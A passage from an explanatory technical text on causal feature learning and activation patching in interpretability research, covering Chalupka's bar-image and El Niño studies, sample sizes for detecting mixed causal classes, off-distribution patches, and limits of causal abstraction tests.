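4. Merge the classes whose representatives have similar effects. The first class joins the fourth and the second joins the third, so the causal variable is whether the walls are red.

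A hundred trials are enough here, but the last step has to allow for sampling error. The second and third classes have the same true effect, a probability of .1, yet their measured frequencies were .04 and .24.

Clustering also introduces errors. When Chalupka asked for six clusters instead of four, one cluster covered hues from about 160 to 190 degrees, crossing a true boundary at 180. This was harmless because hues on both sides of 180 have the same effect. A cluster that crossed the boundary at 90 degrees would have mixed red and non-red walls, even though the theorem's conclusion holds for this system.

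Chalupka and colleagues labelled each bar image with its causal class, trained a small network to predict the labels, and used that network to add or remove a horizontal bar with as few changes as possible. At first, almost 40% of the altered images failed to have the intended effect. After 20 rounds of testing altered images and adding the results to the training data, about 6% failed. These figures measure how well the method alters images, not whether it found the right classes. The classifier trained only on unaltered images was a poor guide to altered ones, and anyone who steers a model by altering its activations risks the same problem.

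Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, applied the method to 13,140 pairs of wind and sea temperature maps of the equatorial Pacific, covering 36 years. They set it to sort each kind of map into four classes. One temperature class matched El Niño, although the method had no information about past El Niños. About 75% of the maps in that class were more than 0.5°C above normal in the region that defines El Niño. Another class matched La Niña, the cold counterpart, with about 85% of its maps more than 0.5°C below normal. Clustering the temperature maps alone did worse, even with many more clusters.

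Nobody can impose a wind pattern on the Pacific, so the study ends at step two and yields hypotheses about causes. The sea also affects the wind, and the theorem assumes there is no such feedback. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge both points but still write that two wind maps in the same class are guaranteed to have the same effect, which doesn't follow.

The CFL software package also relies on clustering alone. Its *What is Causal Feature Learning?* describes estimating P(Y | X) and then clustering the data by that estimate. It states that members of a class should have the same effect, but this is an assumption unless experiments test it.

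### Why one representative is not enough in a network

The last step can merge classes but can't split them, so if a class contains activations with different causal effects, they stay grouped together. This can happen without an unlucky choice of weights, because a deterministic network can have robust violations.

The two-unit network with a yes-or-no target shows how badly this can fail. Its activations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) share an observational class, and (0,0) has its own. But imposing an activation always produces a yes if the second unit is 1, and produces a yes half the time if that unit is 0.

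If (1,0) represents the first class, both representatives have an effect of ½, so the last step merges the two classes. The researcher then concludes that the component has no influence on the answer, although replacing (0,0) with (0,1) raises the probability of a yes from ½ to 1. If (0,1) is the representative instead, the two classes remain separate, but (1,0) is in the wrong one. No choice of representative gives the right partition, even with unlimited data.

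The researcher can draw a new member of the class for each of the 1,000 random inputs, instead of patching the same member into all of them. This helps a little and requires no extra computation. The result is the average effect of the class, which is 5/6 for the three activations here, so the researcher would no longer merge them with (0,0). But the researcher can't tell from the average that the class is mixed.

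### Patching several members of each class

To detect a mixed class, the researcher has to measure several members separately. Suppose that a share q of the class has a different effect from the rest. Then n randomly chosen members all miss this minority with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5%, the researcher needs 59 members for a 95% chance of including at least one from the minority. The number rises to 299 if q is 1% and to about 3,000 if q is 0.1%. Khanzadeh and colleagues give nearly the same rule for catching wrong certificates with random checks. If a share ρ of the allowed interventions would contradict a certificate, about ln(1/β)/ρ random interventions are enough to find a contradiction with probability 1 − β. By this rule, the twenty checks in their experiment could reliably catch only certificates that were wrong on about 15% or more of the allowed interventions.

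The figure of 59 applies to a single class. With 20 classes, a 95% chance of catching a 5% minority in every class that has one requires sampling 117 members from each. Smaller minorities can still be missed. In a class of 500, even 5% is 25 activations, which might matter a great deal to someone trying to suppress a dangerous behaviour.

A researcher who finds a mixed class after patching 59 of its 500 members still doesn't know the effects of the other 441, and must either patch them too or predict their effects from the 59 already measured.

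Random sampling is wasteful if the researcher can list the possible explanations in advance. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested a procedure that intervenes only where the candidate explanations disagree. It needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, about an eighth as many as random probing. Every certificate was correct in the 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates. But all the candidates can be wrong in the same way, as they were in the networks with a hidden bypass, so some random checks are still necessary.

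### Using a richer target

Using a more informative target removes some mixed classes. If the target is the two-unit network's score instead of its yes-or-no answer, there are four observational classes, and patching one member of each recovers the correct causal classes. Similarly, a language model's full output probabilities can separate activations that lead to the same top token with different confidence.

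The researcher can still answer the original question by clustering activations by the score, patching in a representative of each cluster, and merging the clusters whose representatives have the same effect on the answer. This works because the score determines the answer, so two activations that produce the same distribution of scores when patched in also produce a yes equally often.

This reasoning requires the whole distribution, not only its average. Suppose one activation always gives "yes" a probability of .4, while another gives it .8 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. Both average .4, but "yes" is the more likely answer only with the second activation, on half of the inputs. In the El Niño study, Chalupka and colleagues clustered wind maps by the average temperature map each one predicted, because the full distribution was too hard to estimate. They accepted the risk of merging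 wind maps that predict different temperature distributions with the same average.

However, a richer target may put every activation in its own class, and grouping similar predictions to avoid this can bring back mixed classes.

### Learning effects from patched runs

A researcher can also skip the observational classes. Chalupka and colleagues simulated an experiment with 100 neurons in which they imposed 10,000 images, 2,500 for each combination of bars, and recorded one response to each. They estimated how the distribution of responses depends on the imposed image, then clustered the images by their estimated effects. Although one response gives little information about an image's effect, the estimate pools information from similar images. The method found the four correct classes and ignored a strong rhythm that some neurons produced regardless of the image.

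The same approach should work in a network. For each saved activation, the researcher draws one random input, patches the activation into the network's run on that input and records the output. The researcher then trains a model to predict the output from the patched activation, much as a tuned lens does with undisturbed runs. Because the researcher draws the input independently of the activation, the weights on the inputs are P(h) rather than P(h | i), so an ideal predictor would give P(T | do(i)).

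For 10,000 activations this takes 10,000 runs, half as many as patching 20 representatives into 1,000 inputs each. The precision can be similar. If 500 similar activations have the same effect on a yes-or-no answer, pooling their runs gives a standard error of at most 0.022, compared with 0.016 for one representative patched 1,000 times.

| Procedure | Patched runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
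| One member from each of 20 classes, 1,000 inputs each | 20,000 | Can't detect mixed classes |
| 59 members from each class, 1,000 inputs each | 1.18 million | Can miss small minorities |
| All 10,000 activations, 1,000 inputs each | 10 million | Cost |
| All 10,000 activations, one input each, with a trained predictor | 10,000 | Relies on similar activations having similar effects |

Where the last method works, it removes the theorem's main practical advantage, because experiments no longer take much more work than recordings. Chalupka and colleagues note that the method needs effects to vary smoothly. This assumption holds well inside the flat regions of trained language models, but effects can jump at the edges, where a predictor would blur the classes. Testing the predictor on fresh random patches would show how often it is wrong.

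The classes alone don't determine how many variables there are. In the neuron experiment, the four classes of image could be one variable with four values or two variables with two values each. Chalupka and colleagues separate the variables by simplifying the outcome. If the outcome is only whether the neurons pulse together, the vertical bar makes no difference, and the images fall into two classes, those with a horizontal bar and those without. If the outcome is only whether the neurons produce the 30-hertz rhythm, only the vertical bar matters.

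In a language model, this could separate colour from shape if some outputs depended only on colour and others only on shape. But checking every way of grouping the outcomes soon becomes impractical, because four kinds of outcome can be grouped in 15 ways and ten kinds in 115,975.

### Approximate classes

Measured effects are almost never exactly equal, so all these methods need a tolerance. In the El Niño paper, Chalupka and colleagues treat exact macro-variables as an idealisation. They point out that the strict conditions for an exact macro-variable have measure zero, and they expect real systems to meet those conditions only approximately.

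Approximate equality isn't transitive, so unlike exact equality, it doesn't define a partition. Suppose three activations produce a yes with probabilities of .50, .54 and .58 when imposed, and the tolerance is .05. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by .08. Merging every pair within the tolerance, as in the last step of causal feature learning, puts all three in one class. With 20 classes whose effects rise in steps of .04, the same rule could put effects of .10 and .86 together.

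One alternative is to require any two members of a class to be within the tolerance of each other. This limits the error, but the grouping is no longer unique, since .54 could go with either of its neighbours. Fixed bins give a unique grouping but may separate .499 from .501.

Khanzadeh and colleagues do not use classes. Their procedure stops when no two remaining explanations differ by more than .05 on any allowed intervention. If the true explanation is among them, every remaining explanation is within .05 of the network's actual response.

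### Which inputs receive the patch?

Even perfectly measured effects depend on the inputs the researcher patches. Suppose one activation makes a model answer yes to every question about cities and no to every question about people, and another does the reverse. If the test set has equal numbers of city and people questions, both activations produce a yes half the time, so they share a causal class. If 80% of the questions are about cities, the first produces a yes 80% of the time and the second 20%, so they belong to different classes.

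Under Chalupka's lemma on P(h), the first result is a coincidence that almost never happens. But researchers often balance their prompt sets on purpose, which can create this coincidence, and the average then hides two opposite effects.

A stricter test is to patch both activations into the same inputs and compare the outputs on each input. If the outputs differ on 5% of inputs, testing 59 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. Activations that produce the same output on every input have the same effect under any distribution over those inputs, so grouping them this way doesn't depend on how common each input is. This grouping may have many more classes, though.

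Screening for mixed classes also takes less compute when comparing single inputs. The researcher fixes one reference activation from the class, then repeatedly draws another member and a random input, and checks whether the two activations lead to the same answer on that input. If 5% of the members disagree with the reference, each on two-thirds of inputs, then 89 comparisons, or 178 runs, have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. If those members disagree on only 1% of inputs, the same chance requires about 6,000 comparisons. A disagreement identifies activations worth measuring properly, but it doesn't prove that their average effects differ.

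### States that the network never produces

Patching can also activate parts of a network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes of activation, A and B. They use a common method for turning one class into another, adding the average difference between the classes to each B activation, and the network's decision changes to A. For one of the two kinds of B activation, the change comes entirely from a unit that never fires on natural activations in the example. When they move the patched activation back among the natural A activations, the decision no longer changes.

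Grant and colleagues then extend the example so that the result depends on context. The same patch gives the intended answer in some contexts, but in others it gives a third answer that the unpatched network would not have given. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss this. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend checking a varied set and reporting how far the patched activations lie from natural ones.

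They also offer a partial remedy for methods such as DAS, which learn which part of an activation to replace. Suppose a patch is meant to produce an activation that represents "large" and "red". The researcher averages the natural activations that represent both properties, and during training penalizes the patched activation if it is far from this average.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions found by this training also worked better on classes left out of it. Grant and colleagues say that smaller distances reduce the danger without eliminating it, and that they have no general test for which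 departures from the natural distribution are harmful.

The remedy requires labels for the properties of each activation, so the researcher must propose a macro-variable first. It also doesn't solve the problem for do(i) as defined here, where the patched activation is natural and only its combination with the bypass is new. Restricting the patches to inputs similar to those that normally produce i only moves the result back towards P(T | i).

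### Testing a proposed variable

*Causal abstraction* tests a hypothesis about a network's algorithm with interventions. In the naming task, for example, the algorithm might first compute an intermediate variable, the order of the two names, and then use it to choose the answer. The researcher takes the value of this variable from one sentence and inserts it into the algorithm's run on another, which gives a new predicted answer.

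The researcher makes the corresponding patch in the network, called an interchange intervention, and checks whether the network gives the same answer. The share of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A high accuracy is evidence that the network computes something that plays the role of the variable.

To know what to replace, the researcher needs an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. A few of these coordinates should hold the variable. DAS uses a linear map, essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

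Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the test uninformative because, under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs have different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some activation that produces each possible output.

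Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the original inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the replacement, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The first of those two assumptions is realistic because, for generic weights, different prompts have different activations.

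Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models. With a flexible non-linear map, networks with random weights scored 100% on interchange interventions for the naming task, although they couldn't do the task. Trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task either, but the method still found alignments in them, with lower scores than before training. With linear maps, a model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained.

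The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In a simpler task, their non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy for one of three algorithms, probably because the maps were too small. But Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples, so memorising the training examples can't explain the perfect scores on the naming task.

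Requiring a linear map removes the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear encoding is strong. Linear maps can also give misleading results, as the dispute over dormant directions showed.

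The causal partition avoids this objection because it doesn't use an alignment map. The researcher patches whole recorded activations, and the classes depend only on the network, the component, the target and the distribution of inputs. But the partition doesn't show what the classes represent or how the network computes them.

Researchers can still use the partition to test a proposed variable. If the variable captures everything a component contributes to the answer, all activations with the same value of the variable must have the same effect. They can check this by patching several such activations into runs on the same inputs, which doesn't require a map that could itself perform the computation.

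### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Observations support claims about association, such as that certain activations predict a refusal. Interventions support claims about the average effect of a change over the prompts tested. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened on one particular prompt, need stronger support. In a deterministic network, a researcher can test such a claim about a single component by rerunning the same prompt with that component patched, but the result may not hold for other prompts.

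In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the method had established. In a typical case, a patching experiment showed that one set of components could change a behaviour, and the paper called that set "the" circuit for the behaviour, although other components might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

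They compare representations to iron filings. A magnetised filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, patching can reveal a difference between two activations in the same observational class. If a researcher patches 59 members of a class of 500 into news articles and finds that their effects on the answer are within .05 of one another, that is evidence that the other 441 would have similar effects in news articles, and weaker evidence about other kinds of text.
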